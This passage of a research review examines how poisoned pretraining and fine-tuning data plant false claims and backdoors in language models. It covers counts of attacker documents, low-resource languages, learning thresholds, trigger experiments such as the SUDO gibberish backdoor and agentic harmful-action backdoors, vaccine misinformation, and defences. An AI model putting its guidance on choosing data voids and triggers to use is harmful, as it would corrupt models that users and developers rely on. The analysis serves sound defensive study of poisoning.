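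The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. In a test with 4,096 pairs made by random insertion, Wang and colleagues compared nouns that Indonesian shares with Malay against nouns it doesn't. In Indonesian-to-English translation, the attack worked 19% of the time for shared nouns and 32% for the others. The researchers suggest that shared words appear in more clean text, which counteracts the poison, much as genuine documents on a topic might counteract an attacker's. With invented words, which appear in no clean text, the attack worked 91% of the time in Malay-to-Javanese translation but only 10% in Indonesian-to-English, so a lack of competing text cannot fully explain what carries over.

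Adding more poison raised the success rate in the poisoned pair, but the rate in Indonesian to English stayed roughly level. Changing the language mix had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' usual setting is equivalent to α = 2/3, which made Malay–Javanese about five times more prominent relative to Indonesian–English than in the raw data. Giving every pair equal weight produced the highest success in Malay to Javanese and the lowest in Indonesian to English. Reweighting therefore helps an attacker who wants to change answers in a small language, but it may not help one who hopes to reach a large language through a small one.

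The success rates probably don't transfer to chatbots. These were dedicated translation models, and every poisoned pair taught the model a wrong output for a given input. Pretraining uses mostly plain text, where a planted claim is one passage among many and nothing marks it as the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not a very low-resource pair, and that they chose it because very low-resource pairs have too little data to experiment with.

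### When poison stays in its own language

Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share an alphabet and many words, which probably explains much of the spillover. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tamil, which has its own script, by planting Tamil triggers in Tamil–Javanese pairs. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time in that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never worked from English into Indonesian, because the model had learned to react to particular Tamil spellings, which do not appear in an English sentence about the same person.

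A backdoor tied to a spelling may affect only texts that use that spelling. A false claim could spread between languages more easily, since a language model can connect the names of one person or place across languages. Those connections can also make an attack less effective. If a Fijian speaker asks a multilingual model about Paris, the model can draw on what it learned from English and French, and an attacker who wrote a third of all Fijian text would still have written a negligible share of the model's training text about Paris. Planted text is more likely to dominate on subjects that people write about only in the small language, such as a village, a local official or the meaning of an uncommon word.

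Many attacks of this kind would fail earlier, because some developers, including Olmo 3's, keep only English text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tracks planted comments through the same kind of filter. A page passes only if its estimated probability of being English is above 0.65 and it contains at least two common English words. About 40% of the pages that reached this stage passed, close to English's share of Common Crawl. A page written entirely in Fijian or Tigrinya would almost certainly fail, however many copies the attacker published.

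However, the filter evaluates whole pages. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and a Fijian comment of that length under a long English article might well pass. It would then be among the few Fijian sentences in the corpus. A model trained on so little Fijian would probably answer questions in Fijian badly even without the attack.

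## Theory: when a model learns a rare claim, and whose version it learns

A planted claim can fail because the model sees it too rarely to learn it, or because the model learns both the planted claim and the genuine account and then repeats the genuine one. The amount of text an attacker needs for the model to learn the claim depends on the size of the model and of the corpus, while the amount needed for the model to repeat it over the genuine account depends mostly on how much other people have written about the subject.

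### The frequency below which a model learns nothing

A model has a limited number of parameters, so it can't store everything in its training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) compares an ideal model to someone packing a knapsack. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Storing a rule of grammar lowers the loss on almost every page, while storing an obscure person's birthplace lowers it only on the few pages that mention it. An ideal model would store the birthplace only if nothing else that fits in the same space would lower the loss more.

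Suppose that the loss on ordinary web text falls with a model's capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. Language models usually follow a curve of this kind. One more unit of capacity then lowers the loss on ordinary text by αA·M^(−α−1). If the model used that unit for a fact with frequency f in the training text, the loss would fall by roughly f instead. The fact is worth storing only if f is the larger of the two, so the threshold frequency is

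f_thres ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Large models gain less from each extra unit they use on ordinary text, which leaves them room for rarer facts.

To test this, Gu and colleagues invented more than a million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed the biographies into a large web corpus and trained models from scratch, varying the wording each time a biography appeared. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the exact answer when completing a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters scored under 1% when biographies made up 25% of its training text, 7% at 30%, and 58% at 45%.

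Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When 1.28 million biographies made up 40% of its training text, a 410-million-parameter model saw each one roughly 100 times and learned about 80% of the facts in them. When they made up 20%, it learned almost none, even after Gu and colleagues extended training until it had seen each biography about 200 times. The number of exposures alone can't explain this difference.

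Gu and colleagues then measured how the threshold changes with model size. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, from common to rare, and looked for the first group in which a model's accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, so doubling the model's size cuts the threshold to somewhat less than half. The theory predicted a power of 1.283, based on a separate estimate of α, about 0.283, from the loss on web text.

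They found a similar pattern in three families of existing models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often facts appear in training data. This is weaker evidence for data voids, because Mozafari and colleagues found that page views hardly track the amount of text about the least-mentioned entities.

Small models may also fail on rare material because they forget it between exposures. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added two invented tasks to Dolma 1.7 at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare versions. In the small ones, updates from ordinary text tended to undo most of what the model had learned from one example before it saw the next. The model also learned less when the examples came in widely separated bursts, even at the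 same overall frequency. An attacker has little control over spacing, since developers shuffle their data.

### How sharp the threshold is

Performance rises gradually in deployed models but much more sharply in the biographies. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against publication databases. Reference quality rose gradually with both model size and the number of works on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

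Each fact could still have a sharp threshold. A topic includes both famous and forgotten papers, and an average over many different thresholds would look like a smooth slope. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes in real data, where some facts are harder to learn than others. Smith and colleagues also couldn't see the models' training data, and they note that their correlations don't establish a cause.

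The threshold may also change during training. In the small experimental models of *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), rarer sequences tended to appear later in training and needed fewer presentations to be memorised. The largest one-layer model memorised some of them after one presentation.

Other evidence suggests that obscurity can make a claim harder to plant. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models received further training on updated facts. The best predictor of whether they learned a fact was how often the entity had appeared in their original training data, and they never learned the facts about several rare entities. An attacker who invents a name faces no competing text, but has to teach the model the name as well as the claim.

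### From a frequency to a number of documents

Gu and colleagues express their threshold as a frequency, whereas an attacker has to publish some number of documents. The conversion below is an inference from their formula and not one of their results. If each planted document makes the claim once, the required count is the threshold frequency multiplied by the corpus size D:

count ∝ D / M^(α+1)

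Developers often use more text for larger models. If D grows in proportion to M, the count changes as M^(−α), so it falls slowly as models grow. The table shows what happens when the model, the corpus or both become 20 times larger, using both the measured and predicted powers.

| What becomes 20 times larger | Required count, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Model and corpus | 0.4 to 0.6 times |
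| Corpus only | 20 times |
| Model only | 0.02 to 0.03 times |

The count would stay constant if the corpus grew slightly faster than the model, as M to the power 1.15 to 1.28. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a roughly constant count for backdoors. That result is therefore fairly close to what the formula gives, although a backdoor differs from a fact.

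In the middle row, the developer keeps the model the same size and adds ten times as much text on other subjects, so the attacker needs ten times as many documents to reach the threshold. Corpus share therefore does determine whether a model learns a claim at all in this theory, but the share required is tiny. For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was a biography that made up about 0.00003% of the training text, and the formula puts the threshold for a model 20 times larger at a thirtieth to a fiftieth of that. A defender who expects poisoning to take 0.1% of the corpus would overestimate the required share by several orders of magnitude.

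An attacker with a limited budget also does better by concentrating on a few claims. Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training text but removed half of the 1.28 million people, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. Accuracy on the remaining half was 37%, compared with 0.4% for the full set. In another experiment, they added very short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies. When the summaries amounted to 10% of the length of the original text, a model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about twenty times as many. A page that states its claim in one line can therefore be as effective as a long article, and a page that repeats the claim several times may count as more than one exposure.

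### Which version the model repeats

Suppose a model has learned about a topic from documents that disagree. Let *p* be the number of planted documents that make the attacker's claim, and *c* the number of genuine documents that give the competing answer. The number *c* can be much smaller than *g*, the number of genuine documents on the topic, because many of those don't mention the disputed point.

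If the model gives the attacker's answer a probability *q*, its total loss on these documents is

−*p* log *q* − *c* log(1 − *q*)

and this is smallest when *q* = *p* / (*p* + *c*). Training on next-token prediction therefore pushes a model towards repeating each version as often as its documents do. Nothing in the loss refers to which version is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found roughly this result for one consistent false rule in mathematical training data, though scattered errors did somewhat worse.

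By the same arithmetic as for topic share, the attacker needs *p* = *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*) to reach a probability *s*. The planted documents also have to pass the learning threshold, so if T is that threshold as a number of documents, the full condition is

*p* ≥ the larger of T and *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

The table shows the result for an 80% probability in a corpus of ten billion documents. The value T = 250 is only a placeholder, taken from the number that Souly and colleagues used for a backdoor.

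| Genuine documents with the competing answer | Planted documents to outweigh them | Planted documents needed in all | Corpus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.0000025% |
| 200 | 800 | 800 | 0.000008% |
| 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.08% |

The same attack on the same corpus takes 32,000 times as many documents in the last row as in the first.

With these numbers, the threshold determines how many documents an attacker needs for any subject with fewer than about 63 competing documents. Below that cutoff, choosing a more obscure subject doesn't reduce the number needed. The threshold is a placeholder, and a value of 25 would lower the cutoff to about six competing documents.

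The condition may be slightly too strict for contested subjects. Genuine documents about a person also help the model learn the name, so the planted ones might not have to reach the threshold alone. Some attackers also need less than an 80% probability. A chatbot that always gives the most probable answer would repeat the attacker's version every time once *p* exceeded *c*. In the middle row, that takes just over 200 documents, if that many is enough to meet the threshold.

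The planted documents have to agree with each other. If 800 of them were split evenly among ten false birthplaces, each false birthplace would have a probability of 8%, and the true one, at 20%, would be the most probable answer.

### A limit on any defence

The *p* / (*p* + *c*) formula describes a model that copies frequencies, and a better training method might resist planted text better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much poisoned data any method could tolerate. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples the best available learner needs to get a particular case right. They conjecture that in a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/*n* poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If N/*n* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* will contain one of them on average, so even a learner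 that needs very little data is likely to encounter a poisoned example.

They proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, and the one closest to a data void is pure memorisation. An example is learning the mayors of *m* invented towns, where knowing one mayor doesn't help a learner guess the others. The learner has to see an example about a town to know its mayor, so *n* is roughly proportional to *m*. The limit N/*n* is then about N/*m*, the average number of examples per town. With a million examples about 10,000 towns, each town comes up around 100 times, and roughly 100 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the training set, can defeat any defence for a chosen town.

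The amount of tampering an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of genuine documents, as in the simpler formula, but this result covers every training method that learns the answer only from the examples. The proof relies on that condition by assuming that if someone swapped two mayors' names throughout the examples about a town, the learner's answers would swap too. This excludes a learner that favours one name regardless of the examples. The attacker in the conjecture is also stronger than most, because it can delete genuine examples as well as add false ones. The problems all involve choosing among fixed labels, whereas a language model writes free text.

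A larger corpus gives a niche topic no extra protection from poisoning if the number of genuine documents about it stays the same. According to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that learning remains possible if the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. But that result concerns a fixed problem, for which a larger training set brings more genuine examples. If a corpus doubles in size and a small town still has the same 200 documents, a learner has to draw twice as many random documents before it finds one about the town. Both N and *n* double, so the number of poisoned documents that a defence can tolerate stays the same.

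The conjecture also implies that Deep Partition Aggregation, a known defence, is close to the best possible. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned document can affect only one vote. The defence is weak on subjects with few documents. If each model needs 50 genuine documents to learn a fact, 200 documents are enough for four models. The vote then guarantees the right answer against only one poisoned document, because two could corrupt two models and produce a tie.

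### Why a learner can't simply ignore rare claims

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that training a model to disregard anything it has seen only once or twice can make it less accurate on uncommon cases. The paper treats data as a mixture of many groups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and most of these groups are rare. A large dataset will contain many groups with just one example. Some of these are outliers that will never come up again, but others are merely uncommon and will appear again after training. The learner can't distinguish the two from a single example.

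Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

best possible error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples it gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the data. In a numerical example he takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the frequency of each group inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and a learner that doesn't memorise them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than it has to.

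The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If someone mislabels one photograph of a common bird, the learner can work out the right label from all the others. If the photograph is the only one of its species, the learner has nothing to correct it with and does best to accept the label. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, concludes that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples of rare groups. Any general rule that made a model ignore a lone false claim about a small town would also make it ignore lone true ones. Feldman's argument requires the label to be more likely right than wrong given what the learner already knows, so it does not cover absurd claims.

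Feldman's argument seems to conflict with the knapsack theory, in which a model should leave out rare facts, but his ideal learner has unlimited capacity. He notes that compressing a model reduces its accuracy most on rare groups, as one would also expect from the knapsack theory. As models grow, they get closer to his ideal learner, so they should become better at learning obscure facts and, for the same reason, easier to mislead about them.

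### Assumptions that may fail

The counts above treat documents as equal, but spacing, timing and brevity probably give some documents more weight than others. If each planted document has a weight *w* relative to a genuine one, the attacker needs *c* × *s* / ((1 − *s*) × *w*) documents to outweigh the genuine text. At a quarter of the weight, the attacker in the example needs 3,200 documents instead of 800.

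Unequal weights could arise because models learn which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Statements with one random tag always matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and those with another tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags, and it learned more from those with the reliable tag. Nothing in the new data showed which tag was reliable, so the model must have learned this in the earlier training.

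The effect was small, though it grew with model size, and the tags were much more consistent than any real sign of quality. The effect might lead a model to give less weight to spam on a disreputable forum, but it could also lead it to give more weight to a false sentence in Wikipedia. It may offer little protection against an unknown website. In one test, the model absorbed statements with a tag it had never seen even better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result.

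The counts also leave out what a model can infer from related knowledge. A planted claim that Harrold-Oklaunion is in Oklahoma would conflict with maps, county records and weather pages, including many that never address the claim directly, but very little text would contradict a false claim about who ran the town's general store in 1950. In terms of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, related knowledge reduces the number of clean examples a learner needs and so increases the number of poisoned ones it can tolerate. Isolated details should therefore be the easiest claims to plant, even on a subject with a fair amount of genuine text.

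## Experiments with invented trigger phrases

An invented trigger phrase is the extreme case of a data void. The attacker has written every document that contains it, so *c*, the number of competing documents, is zero, and the attacker only has to reach the learning threshold T. Experiments with such triggers therefore measure how many documents a model needs to learn a planted behaviour, and whether that number grows with the rest of the corpus.

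### 250 documents at four model sizes

Most of the evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount of clean text. Across all the models, the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

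Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test whether this worked, they had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the output was visibly garbled.

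The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives approximate readings from charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study.

| Parameters | Standard amount of text | Corpus share of 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began |
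|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 100 to 125 |

The documents' share of the corpus in the last row is less than a twentieth of their share in the first, but the attack worked about as well. If anything, the larger models needed fewer documents. For the two largest, 100 documents may have been almost enough.

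### Other behaviours, and poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour than gibberish, in which three Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training an existing open model, Pythia-6.9B, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

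The attack also needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Each batch held 1,024 examples and produced one update to the model. When batches consisted entirely of poison, the attack needed about four of them, or roughly 4,000 examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. If so, the number of documents only approximates the real requirement. The need for separate updates shouldn't hinder a real attacker much, because a few hundred web pages would rarely share a batch after a developer shuffled the corpus.

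The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. The curve the researchers fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect, raising the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

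In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent carries out a hidden harmful action alongside its assigned task. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and neither did runs in which 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly succeeded once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning experiments with Llama and GPT-3.5.

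Backdoors stayed hidden better when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With this mixture, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. They suggest that the clean lists let the model attribute the difference to the name rather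 than to the task of writing numbers.

The attack still needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, and it weakened again once clean data had diluted the poison to less than one example per batch on average. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and "Michael" is not an invented word. But their results give some reason to think that the amount of clean data can matter.

### Percentages and counts

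Earlier research usually set the attacker's share of the corpus as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and let the attacker write 0.1% of the text. They tested four goals separately. In three, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was to bias the model's comparisons between products or facts without a trigger. They then put every model through post-training.

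The gibberish attack survived post-training almost completely, with gibberish appearing in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger. The bias and the prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating backdoor extracted more text than a hand-written attack on clean models. The backdoor against safety training did not measurably survive, although the trigger still often made answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at lower rates and found that 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The lowest rate that clearly worked was 0.001%.

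This experiment can't show whether the share or the count of poisoned documents matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A rate of 0.001% always meant one million tokens, a little more than twice the 420,000 that worked for Souly and colleagues. The next rate down, 0.0001%, meant 100,000 tokens, which is less than the roughly 168,000 in their unsuccessful sets of 100 documents. The two studies used documents of different lengths and measured gibberish differently, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, their results are compatible and differ mainly in what they imply for larger corpora. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents as long as Souly and colleagues', if the required share stays at 0.001%, but only 250 documents if the required count stays constant.

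The percentage of corrupted text may still be the right measure for damage that doesn't depend on a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text worsened a model's predictions on ordinary text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share of the training text. An attacker trying to make a model worse at everything would therefore need more text for a larger corpus, though this might not be true for an attacker trying to control the model's response to a single rare phrase.

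### Does more clean text raise the threshold?

Gu and colleagues' theory of limited capacity predicts that the required number of documents should fall to about 40–60% of its former value when the model and the corpus both become 20 times larger. The increase from 600 million to 13 billion parameters is slightly more than 20-fold, and the number of documents at which gibberish began fell from 150–250 to 100–125. The theory fits this comparison reasonably well, given that the charts can be read only roughly.

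The idea that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text does much worse when the model stays the same size. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models each start producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents, whether they train on half, all or double the standard amount of text. A fixed share would require four times as many poisoned documents in the largest corpus as in the smallest.

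One pair of results, both from models with 600 million parameters, is especially hard to explain with a frequency threshold. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the smallest corpus of 6 billion tokens, or one per 60 million tokens. It worked with 250 in 24 billion tokens, or one per 96 million, even though the trigger was rarer.

The poison may have been frequent enough in every run that frequency did not limit learning. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a 410-million-parameter model learned biographies that each made up about 0.00003% of its training text. Even 100 poisoned documents in the largest corpus for the 600-million-parameter model made up 0.0007%, more than 20 times as much. The model may have had enough capacity for the backdoor but still needed a certain number of updates to learn it, as the tests with crowded batches suggest. The number of poisoned documents needed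 would then stay constant until the corpus became large enough for frequency to matter, and would then rise in proportion to the corpus.

This comparison can't show where that point lies, because a biography full of facts is too different from a page of random tokens. The location of that point could matter for models that developers train for a long time. Souly and colleagues used about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens would give a 7-billion-parameter model roughly 1,000.

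The backdoor may also be easier to store, because every poisoned document here taught the same rule, whereas Gu and colleagues' models had to memorise up to 1.28 million unrelated biographies. Updates from ordinary text made Huang and colleagues' small models lose rare tasks, but they should interfere less with an invented trigger, which ordinary text doesn't contain. If the model forgets slowly, the amount of clean text between poisoned documents matters less.

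### Whether backdoors survive later training

Slow forgetting also makes a backdoor harder to remove. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching models on clean web text, the backdoor weakened only gradually. In one test its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though all the models switched language almost every time before the clean training began. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed the backdoor more effectively. When all the poison came early in the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

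Far fewer examples were enough to weaken the backdoor when they addressed the planted behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, a method they call simulated alignment. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the full set of 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia.

This may explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish survived and their attack on safety training did not. Safety training contains many examples of the model refusing harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the attacker planted. Few developers would write examples that teach a model not to produce gibberish after a phrase they don't know about. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained may simply have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour properly.

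*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that ordinary post-training can leave a backdoor intact. The researchers planted a harmful action in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on unpoisoned data as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and checked whether the planted action appeared in any of them. With the most effective trigger, it appeared for the 4-billion-parameter model on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. At the end, about 51% of individual attempts included the action.

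Larger models seem more vulnerable in this setting. At the end of training, the trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest of the three models and 51.9% in the middle one. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite trend for a planted bias with no trigger. After fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias from pretraining, while those with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Ordinary training examples could unintentionally correct a general bias, but they are much less likely to correct the response to a rare trigger.

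### Complicated behaviours need more documents

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison, and 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. The table shows their results for a trigger made of rare characters, measured after all post-training.

| Parameters | Training text | Poisoned documents | Corpus share | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
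| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
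| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

These documents were roughly 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more, and still had almost no effect. The number of documents an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on whether the behaviour has to last through post-training, which Souly and colleagues' gibberish models never underwent.

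The table doesn't show whether count or share matters for the harder behaviour. If only the count mattered, the three runs with 50,000 documents should have had similar success rates, but they ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. Share doesn't explain the differences either, since the run with the highest share of the three had the lowest success rate. Each row is a single training run, and results can vary widely by chance. When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times at 0.1%, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

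More complicated triggers also require more training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that should activate only when several different phrases appear together. The number of examples needed grew with the number of phrases, and with ten phrases most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as today's leading ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than 120 times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Because of this gap, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that so few documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading model. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.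 It thinks attackers are limited more by the difficulty of getting any particular page into a training set than by the number of documents they need.

An invented trigger also has to reach the model after training. Users won't type it by accident, so the attacker must either type it into the chatbot or place it in something the model will read, such as a web page. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem with their most effective trigger, any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company could type in an ordinary request. The backdoor worked just as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. At the 0.1% rate, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare characters. The two tests used different requests, and the planted action fitted more naturally into those with file paths,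 so the trigger may account for only part of the gap.

The company's name is common on the web, but file paths that contain it are probably rare, so an attacker can find a data void inside a well-covered subject.

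## Experiments where planted text competes with genuine text

Most subjects, unlike an invented trigger, have some genuine text that competes with planted documents. If models roughly copy the frequencies in their training data, as the formula *p* / (*p* + *c*) assumes, they should repeat a planted claim more often when it makes up a larger share of the text on the disputed point. Researchers have trained models on planted falsehoods about vaccines, brands and mathematics, mostly to test whether the models learn them at all, but some of the results also provide evidence about the effect of topic share.

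### Vaccine misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted fake medical articles in The Pile, an open training corpus that combines 22 collections. In their supplement, they class seven of these collections as vulnerable to false text from outsiders: Common Crawl, a second web crawl, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange and two sets of video subtitles. They count Wikipedia as stable because its volunteers police it, but acknowledge that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. These less popular articles are the most likely to cover a data void.

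Most mentions of the medical terms in the search came from PubMed abstracts and full papers, although Common Crawl also supplied a substantial share. Someone who can only publish web pages therefore competes with a large medical literature on common conditions. The competition is weaker on narrower subjects. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

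For each term they attacked, Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 articles with advice that contradicted accepted medicine. They then trained six 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens each, with fake articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the text. Even 0.5% is about 157 million tokens, equivalent to some 260,000 articles, more than most attackers could hope to place.

A vaccine misinformation test needed much less planted text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the paper, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

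The topic share was probably small too, but Alber and colleagues did not calculate it. If the 100 billion tokens included 50,000 genuine documents about vaccines, 2,000 fake ones would have a topic share of about 4%. A model that copied frequencies would then become only slightly more likely to repeat the misinformation, which is compatible with the small increase they found. The 50,000 figure is assumed, so this is only a rough consistency check.

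To measure harm, Alber and colleagues reviewed hundreds of continuations the models generated from prompts that combined a medical term with a phrase such as "may cause" or "side effects of". These were raw continuations, so the results don't show how much of the misinformation would remain after post-training.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which cover medicine broadly. A model can do well on them while giving bad advice about a few subjects. The benchmarks would be even less likely to reveal a false claim about something obscure.

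Alber and colleagues also built a check for a model's answers. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple claims, such as that a drug treats a particular disease, and a program looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.7%. This implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

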